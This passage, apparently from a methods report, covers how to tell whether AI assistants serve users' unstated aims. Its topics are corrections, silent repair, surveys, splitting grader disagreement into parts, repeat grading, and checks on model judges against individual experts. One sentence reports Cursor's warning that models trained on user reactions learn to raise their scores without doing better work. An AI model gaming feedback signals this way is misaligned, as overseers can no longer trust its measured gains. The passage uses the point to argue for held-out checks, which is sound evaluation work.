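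When a user corrects an answer, the evaluator learns something about the user's aim that the original request left out. The evaluator can then give the first answer two grades, each from 0 to 2. One is for literal compliance, or how well the answer addresses the request as written. The other is for how well it serves the intent that the correction revealed. The scrolling meme page might get 2 for literal compliance and 0 for intent, which would make it a candidate misread aim. An answer that gets 0 for both is an ordinary failure. The evaluator still has to check that the answer is correct, because an answer can address the request and be false.

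Graders who haven't read the user's feedback can easily miss the problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers with and without that feedback, and selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the user's complaint. A model judge that saw the request but not the feedback preferred that revision in 34% of real cases for one model and 54% for another. These figures are uncertain because a second model judge decided which revisions fixed the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). In a separate test on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged, the second judge agreed with annotators much better (a kappa of 0.81). The first judge also did better, but still chose the fixed answer only 55% and 81% of the time for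 the two models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to remove feedback that would not apply to everyone who sent the same request, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed the filter. Filtering makes sense for training a general assistant, but an evaluator studying fit should keep the removed feedback, because it includes the preferences of atypical users.

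Grading by later correction introduces hindsight bias. After reading the programmer's question about the next page, graders see page controls as the obvious meaning of "paginate" and may blame the agent for missing something that was unclear at the time. The user may also have formed the aim only after seeing the answer, as happens with criteria drift. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The user was supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and changing the requirements in 5%. This suggests most corrections don't come from an announced change of plan, though users may not realise that an answer has changed what they want.

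To limit the bias, the evaluator can first show several programmers the conversation up to the request and ask each what the user wants. If four out of five expect page controls, the agent could have inferred the aim. If they split evenly between page controls and scrolling, it should probably have asked. The grade for intent stays at 0 either way, because the answer did not serve this user, but the agent is less to blame in the second case. The evaluator should also mix in conversations in which the user moved on, so that graders don't know in advance that every answer disappointed someone.

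### Silent repair

In silent repair, the user fixes or works around a poor answer without telling the assistant. It can make the worse-served of two groups look better served. Suppose experts and novices each send 1,000 requests. The figures are invented:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Misread aims | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Share of those users who complain | 30% | 70% |
| Visible in the log | 60 (6%) | 70 (7%) |
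| Not visible | 140 | 30 |

The assistant here misreads experts' aims twice as often as novices', but an evaluator who counts complaints will conclude that it serves experts slightly better, because the visible rates are 6% for experts and 7% for novices. The visible rate is *m* × *c*, where *m* is the rate of misread aims and *c* is the share of those cases in which the user complains. Because *m* is twice as high for experts, the order reverses whenever their *c* is less than half that of novices. If the complaints are genuine, the visible rates are still useful as minimums for the true rates of misread aims.

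A large share of failures probably stays invisible, but nobody has measured it well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common type, the "silent mismatch", is close to a misread aim. The assistant answers a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that nobody points it out. However, 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

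Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of those that remained were again invisible. The design almost guaranteed this second result, because no user saw the new answers.

In coding, novices may complain less than experts, so a count of complaints could make experts look worse served than they are. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts in other fields may behave differently. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often see that something is broken.

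An evaluator comparing complaint rates also needs to measure expertise independently of complaints. Anthropic's model rated users' expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. It might therefore give a lower rating to experts who fix Claude's mistakes without mentioning them, which would make experts as a group appear to complain more than they do. Asking users about their training and experience would avoid this.

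### Reaching users who don't complain

One remedy is to briefly survey users after randomly chosen answers, whether or not they have complained. Evaluators can ask whether the answer served its purpose and, if not, whether the user told the assistant, fixed the answer, went elsewhere or gave up. At the rates above, replies from 500 experts and 500 novices would show a difference of about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is enough to rank the two groups correctly. The replies would also show that about 30% of the misread experts had complained. Evaluators could then divide the visible 6% by 0.30 to recover the 20%, and use the same correction on later logs until users' habits change.

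People who were badly served may ignore the survey. If 40% of misread experts reply and 60% of the others do, the apparent rate is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

instead of 20%. The evaluator should try to reach a random sample of those who did not reply, and keep surveys rare enough that people don't tire of them. Users also can't report a problem they haven't noticed. The statistician whose warning disappeared might say that the answer was fine, so some of the surveys should come a week later.

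With users' consent, the evaluator can also track what they do with an answer afterwards. If the dietitian copies twelve breakfasts into a handout and deletes the seven that need cooking without mentioning it, only the edits will show the repair. The evaluator can ask users about a small random sample of edits to learn whether each one fixed an error, served the aim or was a matter of taste.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tracks how often its agent's edits stay in a project and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. When it compared versions of its model in live use, a newer version's edits stayed 2.28% more often, and its users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Cursor also trains its models on users' reactions, and warns that models trained this way learn to raise their scores without doing better work. An evaluator should therefore keep some surveys out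 of training and check that their results improve along with the tracked measures.

Finally, the evaluator can contact a random sample of users whose conversations stopped abruptly. Some users stop early because they already have enough help to continue alone, as in 7% of the interruptions of Claude that Anthropic analysed. The sample should include people who have given up on the assistant. Suppose the assistant misreads the aims of 20 out of 100 experts half the time and those of the other 80 only 12.5% of the time, for an average of 20%. If the 20 stop using it, the average among those who remain falls to 12.5%, even though no answer has improved. To avoid mistaking this for progress, the evaluator should choose the group of users at the start and keep following all of them, including those who leave.

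## Telling real differences between experts from noise

Experts often grade the same answer differently, whether it comes from a study or a usage log. If the differences come from carelessness, an evaluator can average the scores and lose little information. But if the graders had different aims in mind, averaging hides that the answer served one aim and failed the other.

### Five reasons for a disagreement

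Suppose two outside statisticians grade an answer to the request "My mixed-effects model won't converge. How do I fix it?" One gives it 9 out of 10 and the other gives it 3. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One grader skipped the paragraph on comparing estimates | The grader scores the answer again later, without seeing the first score |
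| Leniency | One grader scores everything higher | Compare the two graders' averages over the same answers |
| Different readings of the request | One takes "fix it" to mean removing the warning, the other to mean finding out what is wrong | Each grader restates the request in their own words |
| Different professional standards | One would keep every random effect the design allows, the other only those the data support | Give both graders the same aim and ask which rule they applied |
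| Different aims | One imagines a user who cares about the experimental conditions, the other a user who studies how participants differ | Show both graders the task owner's sealed note and have them score again |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws a similar list from 132 publications and ten interviews, and adds cases where the material lacks information the grader needs. It also describes earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay the graders, which doesn't help if the instructions were unclear.

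Differences in standards often come from training. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model's replies to people who had posted about their distress online. Some replies endorsed the user's account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. Raters recorded whether a behaviour was present before rating how strong it was, which separates those who missed the behaviour from those who noticed it but thought it mild.

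The last three causes in the table can overlap. A grader who reads "fix it" as "remove the warning" has probably also assumed an aim. The evaluator should therefore ask graders to restate the request before showing them the note.

### Splitting a score into four parts

A simple model separates some of these causes:

score = answer quality + grader leniency + grader-by-answer interaction + repeat noise

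Answer quality is the average score graders give an answer. Leniency is how far a grader's scores are, on average, above or below the overall average. The interaction is how much a grader's score for a particular answer consistently differs from what quality and leniency predict. Repeat noise is how much the score changes when the same grader scores the same answer again.

In this invented example, two statisticians each grade four answers twice:

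| Answer | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second | A's average minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: switch optimizers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X: check that the condition effects agree | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Y: find out how many random effects the data support | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | −2 |
| Z: a long answer that covers both | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A's first score for X is 10. The four scores for X average 6, and A's scores average 1 point above the overall mean of 5, so A's leniency adds 1 and the predicted score is 7. A's two scores for X average 9, which is 2 points above the prediction, so the interaction is +2. The remaining point is noise, so 10 = 6 + 1 + 2 + 1.

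If A were just more lenient than B, A would score every answer about 2 points higher. The gap is 2 points for W and Z, but 6 for X and −2 for Y. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the graders' second scores never differ from their first by more than 2 points. A single score has a standard deviation of about 1, so noise alone would typically move the gap by about 1 point, but the gaps for X and Y are each 4 points away from the expected 2.

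A difference in aims between experts A and B can show up only in the interaction between grader and answer, as when A ranks answer X first and B ranks answer Y first. Leniency can't explain this pattern because it raises or lowers all of a grader's scores equally. However, an aim that none of the answers serves would look just like harshness, so the evaluator should include at least one answer written for each plausible aim. An interaction doesn't prove that the aims differ, since different readings or standards can produce the same pattern.

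With only the first scores, the gaps would be 3, 7, −3 and 1. The same interaction could produce these gaps, but so could two graders with identical views whose scores vary at random with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A single round of scores from these two graders isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Graders can differ much more in overall leniency than in how they treat particular scenarios. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) reports both kinds of variance for human and automated graders who scored teachers' responses to classroom scenarios. On the second of two tasks, the variance was 6.343 for leniency and only 0.129 for graders treating scenarios differently. An evaluator can remove leniency by subtracting each grader's average, provided the graders scored the same answers.

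### Grading the same answer again

The same problem arises when graders choose between two answers. Suppose half of a group of statisticians choose X and half choose Y. They may belong to two firm camps, or each may be choosing almost at random. They may also have no preference and be choosing only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices on a question cannot distinguish these cases, however many the evaluator collects. But repeated choices by the same graders can measure lasting disagreement:

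D_different − D_same = τ / 2

D_different is the probability that two graders disagree, D_same is the probability that one grader contradicts their own earlier choice, and τ measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If two statisticians disagree 50% of the time and one statistician, grading again, changes their choice 10% of the time, τ is 0.8. Repeated grading doesn't show whether a grader who changes their choice is indifferent or erratic, so the form also needs a "no preference" option.

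Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. The formula also assumes that a grader's two choices are linked only by the grader's lasting preference. Graders who remember their first choice will tend to repeat it, which makes τ too large. The evaluator can reduce this effect by waiting between the two choices, reversing the order of the answers and mixing in new answers.

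Few researchers ask graders to rate the same item twice, and there is no agreed waiting time between ratings. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how consistent graders were with themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is an exception. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was low, at 0.373 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their rankings of the pairs were only moderately correlated (0.467), so differences in leniency alone don't explain the disagreement. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that the annotators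 had steady, differing views of what makes two responses similar.

Having the same expert repeat a judgment can also show which part of it is unstable. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they put the boundaries in much the same places but chose different labels. An evaluator should therefore measure how much an expert's repeated judgments vary separately for correctness and for fit.

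For yes-or-no judgments, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, show how to estimate the noise in a single label. Let p be the probability that a label differs from the one the grader would give most often, and r the rate at which graders contradict themselves. Then

r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If graders contradict themselves 10% of the time, about 5% of their individual labels are slips. Gordon and colleagues used such estimates to remove noise from a large set of labels for toxic online comments. Published models had scored up to 0.95 against the majority label, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a system that always predicted the majority label could score only 0.73 against each person's own usual label. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after they removed the estimated noise.

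### How noise shrinks a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a grader's scores that is stable:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

The correlation between a grader's first and second scores estimates it. In the table above, that correlation is 0.88 for both A and B. Noise makes two graders look less alike than they are, according to a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

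observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The first scores of A and B correlate at 0.13. Dividing by 0.88 to correct for noise raises this to only 0.15, so noise explains almost none of their disagreement. Suppose another pair of graders correlates at 0.30, but each has a reliability of only 0.40. Their true correlation would be 0.75, which means they largely agree but grade inconsistently. Without repeat scores, the second pair would seem to agree only a little more than the first. A real study would need many more than four answers, because small samples give very imprecise estimates of both correlation and reliability.

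The formula for correcting the correlation between two experts should use each expert's agreement with themselves as the measure of reliability. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a different kind of reliability, with coefficients of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, given two tasks and two raters. Coefficients of this kind treat lasting differences in how raters rank the work as error. That suits an exam, where a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on who read the essay, but in the formula it would count the experts' different aims as noise.

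Published agreement figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 71% agreement between GDPval's graders and the 68% acceptance rate for human-written code in METR's study may each reflect both slips and lasting differences between experts.

### The aim-reveal test

Once repeated grading has shown that a disagreement is stable, the evaluator can test whether it arose because graders assumed different aims. Graders first judge the answers with only the request and files. The evaluator then shows some of them the task owner's sealed note, and everyone judges the answers again. If the graders had assumed different aims, those who see the note should disagree less.

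The test needs a control group because looking a second time can itself change how much graders agree. Suppose 40 outside statisticians act as graders and choose between X and Y, and the owner's note says the model is for studying how participants differ. The evaluator assigns the graders to two groups of 20. In each group, ten first choose X and ten choose Y, so 53% of the pairs of graders disagree.

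| | First choices (X–Y) | Second choices (X–Y) | Pairs who disagree the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the note | 10–10 | 2–18 | 19% |
| Did not see it | 10–10 | 10–10 | 53% |

In the control group, two of the 20 graders changed their choices, one in each direction, so graders contradict themselves about 10% of the time. Subtracting this from the disagreement between graders leaves 43 percentage points of lasting disagreement without the note and 9 with it. The note removed about four fifths of the lasting disagreement, so most of these graders disagreed because they had pictured different users.

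If the note makes no difference, the graders may have different professional standards, or the note may lack the information needed to settle their disagreement. The evaluator can ask each grader which rule they applied, then show them new pairs of answers that differ only on that point. If disagreement falls equally among graders who saw the note and those who didn't, reviewing the answers a second time caused the drop.

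The evaluator should check whether the note moves graders' choices towards the owner's, as well as whether the graders agree, because the note could lead all of them to the same wrong answer. If the graders who saw the note all choose Y and the owner prefers Z, the note has left out part of the aim. This may be common, since in the study by Lin and colleagues, adding experts' stated criteria often didn't help a model predict those experts' scores.

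A matched-aims pair allows a stronger version of the test. Half the graders read the note from the statistician who cares about conditions, and the other half read the note from the one who studies participants. If the notes convey the aims, the first group should move towards X and the second towards Y. If both groups move towards the longer answer, reading any note may have made them reward detail.

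### From discarding disagreement to studying it

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators mostly as a fault in the data. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that it contains information and proposed an approach called CrowdTruth. They asked 15 or more people to label the relation between two medical terms in a sentence, and kept the full count of answers. When a sentence said that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". When it said that antibiotics were in short supply, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, the annotators disagreed because the sentence did not clearly express any relation.

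Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced people into choices they did not believe in. To identify careless workers, they set aside the least clear sentences, then flagged anyone who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They report that this was over 90% effective. The method has a serious weakness with experts, because an atypical user with an unusual aim also disagrees with everyone and would look careless. Repeating items can distinguish the two, because the atypical user gives the same answers again.

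A majority vote overrides annotators with relevant experience when they are in the minority. It can also make labels inconsistent, because different groups of annotators may label sentences containing the same phrase and judge it differently. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) instead trained a model with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator. On seven hate speech and emotion tasks, it predicted majority labels as well as or better than a model trained directly on them. The spread of its outputs also tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

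*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a system choose whose judgments count. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, then combines the predictions for a chosen jury. The model's average error for individual jurors was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted one rating for everyone. Juries chosen by 18 online moderators changed 14% of the system's decisions. For expert work, an evaluator could assemble a jury of statisticians who study individual differences, instead of averaging over the whole profession.

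*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found similar disagreements in two datasets where several people had compared the same pair of AI assistant responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten kinds, and a case could have more than one. Length was a cause in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Requests with more than one valid interpretation, the kind closest to a misread aim, were a cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%.

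Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, but they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators to judge the pairs again. An annotator who chooses the longer response today might choose the shorter one next week. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, but this analysis has no repeat judgments either.

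### Modelling individual graders

Recent work tries to describe what each grader values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds a small, readable model of how each annotator decides whether a text is safe. It lists 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and uses a language model to detect which ones each text contains. It then learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, led each annotator to label a text unsafe. Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, an evaluator can compare the models directly. For the statisticians, the concepts might include "compares several optimizers" and "explains how participants vary". A's model would give more weight to the first, and B's to the second.

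The models predicted more than 80% of labels correctly when the annotators were language models, and recovered policy differences that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to human ratings, where it pointed to misunderstood instructions, unclear rules and differences between demographic groups. A model of this kind can show what experts reward even when they can't state their criteria. But it can only find patterns in the concepts on its list, and each expert has to grade many answers first.

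Grouping similar graders reduces the amount of data needed from each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters graders who tend to agree and then models the clusters. One shared model for all the clusters worked better than separate models or a majority vote.

Patterns across many comparisons can sometimes reveal lasting differences without repeat judgments. Suppose one expert ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Together, they prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. With enough votes, a cycle like this can't come from random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to recover the separate rankings behind such data. It mainly studies language models' choices, but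 human choices in moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common rankings.

Clustering and mixture models rely on patterns shared by several graders or many choices. Gordon and colleagues noted that this limits a version of their own method that estimates noise without repeated grading. That version works poorly for a person whose views are stable but unlike any group's. An evaluator who wants to detect atypical experts therefore still needs to have experts grade some answers twice.

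### When disagreement is only error

The opposing view is that most disagreement comes from carelessness or a vague rubric, and that training annotators better would remove it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement noise and recommends fixing the mistakes or clarifying the task. It reserves "signal" for cases where annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. By that standard, disagreement on many expert tasks could be mostly noise, since a statistician's views on optimizers have little to do with personal identity.

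In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between their first scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.237. When two annotators scored the subset again, the correlation between their new scores was 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. They seem to have moved towards a shared understanding of the task. However, the subset included texts on which the first scores had differed by more than 50 points. Gaps that large are partly due to chance and tend to shrink when texts are scored again, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

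In other cases, the disagreement comes from one person. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined, and that this annotator agreed with the two returning ones only slightly more often than chance. If the newcomer gave the same labels when asked again, they might be applying a different standard, possibly a better one, and training or replacing them could be a mistake.

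How graders read can also indicate how careful they were. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who agreed were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. The rereading result suggests that some disagreement comes from hasty reading, and the back-and-forth result suggests that some comes from close calls, which training is less likely to remove.

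If a rubric is vague, graders should disagree about the same answers, whoever the graders are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in text labelling, where language models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that also divided people. This suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. If each grader instead has consistent preferences of their own, a clearer rubric may only hide the differences between them.

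To find out whether training graders removes errors or only teaches them a shared convention, an evaluator can train a random half of them and compare both halves' judgments with those of the task owners. Suppose training raises agreement between graders from 70% to 90%. If their agreement with the owners also rises, from 60% to 80%, training has removed errors. If it stays at 60%, the graders have learned a convention that does not reflect what the owners want. The evaluator should also have the owners judge some answers twice, because a grader can't be expected to agree with an owner more often than the owner agrees with their own earlier judgments.

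Experts' later behaviour is a further check. If expert A later uses answers like X in real work and expert B uses answers like Y, their scores reflected a difference that matters to them. If both use the same kind of answers, a difference in their scores was probably noise or a matter of taste.

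## Checking model judges and simulated users against individual experts

Few evaluators can get enough expert time to have every answer graded even once. Many instead use a model judge to grade the answers, or a simulated user to take the expert's place in the conversation. Both are practical to rerun for every new model, but evaluators have to check that they detect the same misunderstandings of a user's aims that an expert would.

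### What a stand-in has to get right

A model judge scores an answer using the request, some instructions and often a rubric or a reference answer. Without a record of the user's aim, it can overlook that aim just as the assistant did. Even with the statistician's sealed note, the judge has to detect that switching optimizers leaves the real question unanswered, and penalise this as heavily as the statistician would.

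A simulated user is a language model given a private description of a person, including what they know and what they want. It writes the user's messages, decides when to end the conversation, and sometimes rates the assistant afterwards. Unlike the judge, it is usually given the whole aim, and the difficulty is acting like someone who hasn't spelled it out. It has to omit what the expert would omit, object when the expert would, and avoid inventing facts.

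### Agreement on a rubric's items

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, present 1,100 tasks in law and finance, written by 182 professionals. The author of each task also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for it, with weights from −10 to 10. A model judge marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights.

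Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 3 and −5, and the last penalizes a fault. An answer that meets the first two criteria and commits the fault scores (10 + 7 − 5)/20, or 60%.

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models mark the same answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By macro F1, the experts agreed slightly better with each other (0.813) than with GPT-4.1 (0.802). On both measures, the best judges marked the criteria about as an expert would, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

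This result validates the marking, given the criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover what the person asking wanted. Suppose a rubric for the convergence question requires an answer to name another optimizer and give working code for it. Two experts and a judge could agree on every item and correctly give full marks to an answer that only explains how to switch optimizers, because the rubric has no item on whether the data support the model.

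The other checks on the rubrics have the same gap. Independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant, but this doesn't show whether any criteria were missing. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric and could have added criteria, but that expert hadn't asked the question. The instructions also required criteria that most readers would mark the same way. This rule probably raises agreement, and it discourages rubric writers from including anything that only they could judge.

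To test whether a rubric covers what task owners want, an evaluator can have the owners accept or reject answers without seeing the rubric, then look at the high-scoring answers they reject. If owners reject 10 of 50 high-scoring answers, and 7 of those rejections are for reasons the rubric doesn't mention, the rubric is missing part of the aim in at least 7 of the 50 cases (14%).

### Judging whether an answer served a goal

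Model judges are less reliable when they have to decide whether an answer helped. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, study goal displacement, in which an assistant offers warmth and reassurance instead of the help someone asked for. For example, when someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, the assistant might tell them to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but not mention filing for unemployment.

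The benchmark has 230 scenarios, and its two authors scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each. For each reply, the rater mentally removed every purely supportive sentence and checked whether a useful reply remained. This deletion test detects displacement, in which support takes the place of useful help. In scenarios with a hard fact that rules out the obvious answer, displacement ranged from 0.0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. The reverse failure, in which the user wants only comfort and the assistant starts solving problems, reached 41.9% for Mistral 7B. DeepSeek-V3 showed no displacement in the first kind of scenario but made the reverse mistake in 22.9% of cases, so a low rate of one doesn't imply a low rate of the other.

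Two outside raters who scored 191 of the replies agreed on the severity of displacement at a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.79. The averaged scores of two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, agreed with those raters at only 0.49, but at 0.72 on whether a reply had recognised the hard facts of the situation. The users had stated their goals, so tacit aims would be a harder test. Newer judges may do better, but Ariel and Laban use model judges only for screening and base every comparison between models on human scores.

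### How a judge can fail one expert

Agreement with a group of experts can hide sharp disagreement with one of them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models gave to the same 15 essay answers, using the same grading regulation and reference answers. On two of the three questions, everyone gave similar marks. On the other, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides it, and the regulation doesn't specify how to mark that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

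Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but its marks across all 15 answers correlated at only 0.22 with that examiner's. The marks of three leading models agreed much more closely than the examiners' did (0.77 against 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which an evaluator could easily mistake for greater reliability. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge by its agreement with the whole panel will favour the majority's reading, since a judge that marked like the strict examiner would score worse. Fifteen answers is a small sample, and the contested ones all come from one question, but the pattern held across large and small models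 from many companies.

An invented example shows how far the usual statistics can mislead. Amira, Ben and Carla are statisticians who each accept or reject the same 100 answers. Amira and Ben care about differences between experimental conditions, while Carla studies how participants differ. All three agree on 54 answers. Carla disagrees with the other two on 34, Amira on 6 and Ben on 6. A model judge gives the majority's verdict on every answer except five of the 54 on which all three agree.

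The judge therefore matches the majority 95% of the time. On average, it agrees with each of the three experts 80% of the time, while pairs of experts agree with each other 69% of the time. By the standard used for PRBench's judges, it looks better than a human grader, but it agrees with Carla on only 61 answers. If everyone accepts about half of the answers, the two would agree on about 50 by chance.

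Averaging the experts' grades can have a similar effect. When Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters judge whether replies endorsed a distressed user's account of events, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40. Two model judges agreed with the average of the raters' scores at 0.63 or better. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the model judges outperformed the raters, because averaging removes some of each rater's individual judgment. An evaluator studying fit may therefore lose an expert's individual aim by averaging.

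### A test that rewards the majority view

The same problem affects a more careful procedure. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model or that annotator is closer to the rest of the group. For each annotator, the evaluator calculates the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the reverse is true, so ties count towards both. The model beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 percentage points for trusted experts. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

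In the example, the judge is at least as close to Ben and Carla as Amira is on 95 answers, and Amira is at least as close as the judge on 94. With the allowance, the judge wins, and the figures for Ben are the same. When Carla is left out, the judge scores 95 and she scores 66. The judge therefore passes by beating all three experts, with its widest margin over Carla, the one it represents worst. Carla loses because her verdicts differ from her colleagues', even if hers are exactly right for her own work.

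*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, uses this test to justify replacing experts with a group of model judges. The judges beat all three legal experts, even with no allowance. But the experts' marks differed by 1.95 points out of 10 on average, so an expert with a consistent minority view could have lost in the same way as Carla.

Calderon and colleagues designed the test to check whether a model represents a group, and they suggest changes for cases where minority opinions matter or only one expert is available. The single-expert version compares how closely the model and non-experts match that expert's labels. An evaluator can adapt this version by testing whether a model judge predicts a task owner's verdicts better than another statistician does.

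### Comparing the judge with each expert's own consistency

A better check uses repeat grading to compare the judge's agreement with each expert to that expert's agreement with their own earlier grades.

| | Judge agrees with expert | Expert agrees with own earlier verdicts | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 89% | 91% | 2 |
| Ben | 89% | 90% | 1 |
| Carla | 61% | 92% | 31 |

The judge predicts Amira's and Ben's verdicts nearly as well as their own previous verdicts do. It does far worse for Carla, and carelessness on her part can't explain the gap, because she is the most consistent of the three. The evaluator should keep having Carla grade her own tasks, or give the judge her sealed note and some of her past verdicts and test it again on new answers.

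A judge can agree with an expert more often than the expert agrees with herself. If Carla contradicts herself 8% of the time, about 4% of her individual verdicts are slips, by the formula of Gordon and colleagues given earlier. A judge that always predicted her usual verdict would match about 96% of her grades, compared with 92% for Carla herself.

The comparison needs enough answers from each expert. With 100 answers, the margin of error on Carla's 61% is about 10 points, and with 30 it would be about 17. Thirty answers would be enough to detect a gap as large as Carla's, but not a gap of 10 points. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long answers to clinical questions, measures both experts' agreement with themselves and their agreement with a model judge, so it is feasible to collect the necessary data.

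The judge's consistency needs checking too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that over three runs on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement between Llama 3.1's grades had an alpha of only 0.265, and DeepSeek-R1's had 0.507. Fixing the judge's settings to always return the same grade would remove this variation, but the grade could still be wrong. The evaluator should run the judge several times and report how much its grades change.

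### Where simulated users differ from people

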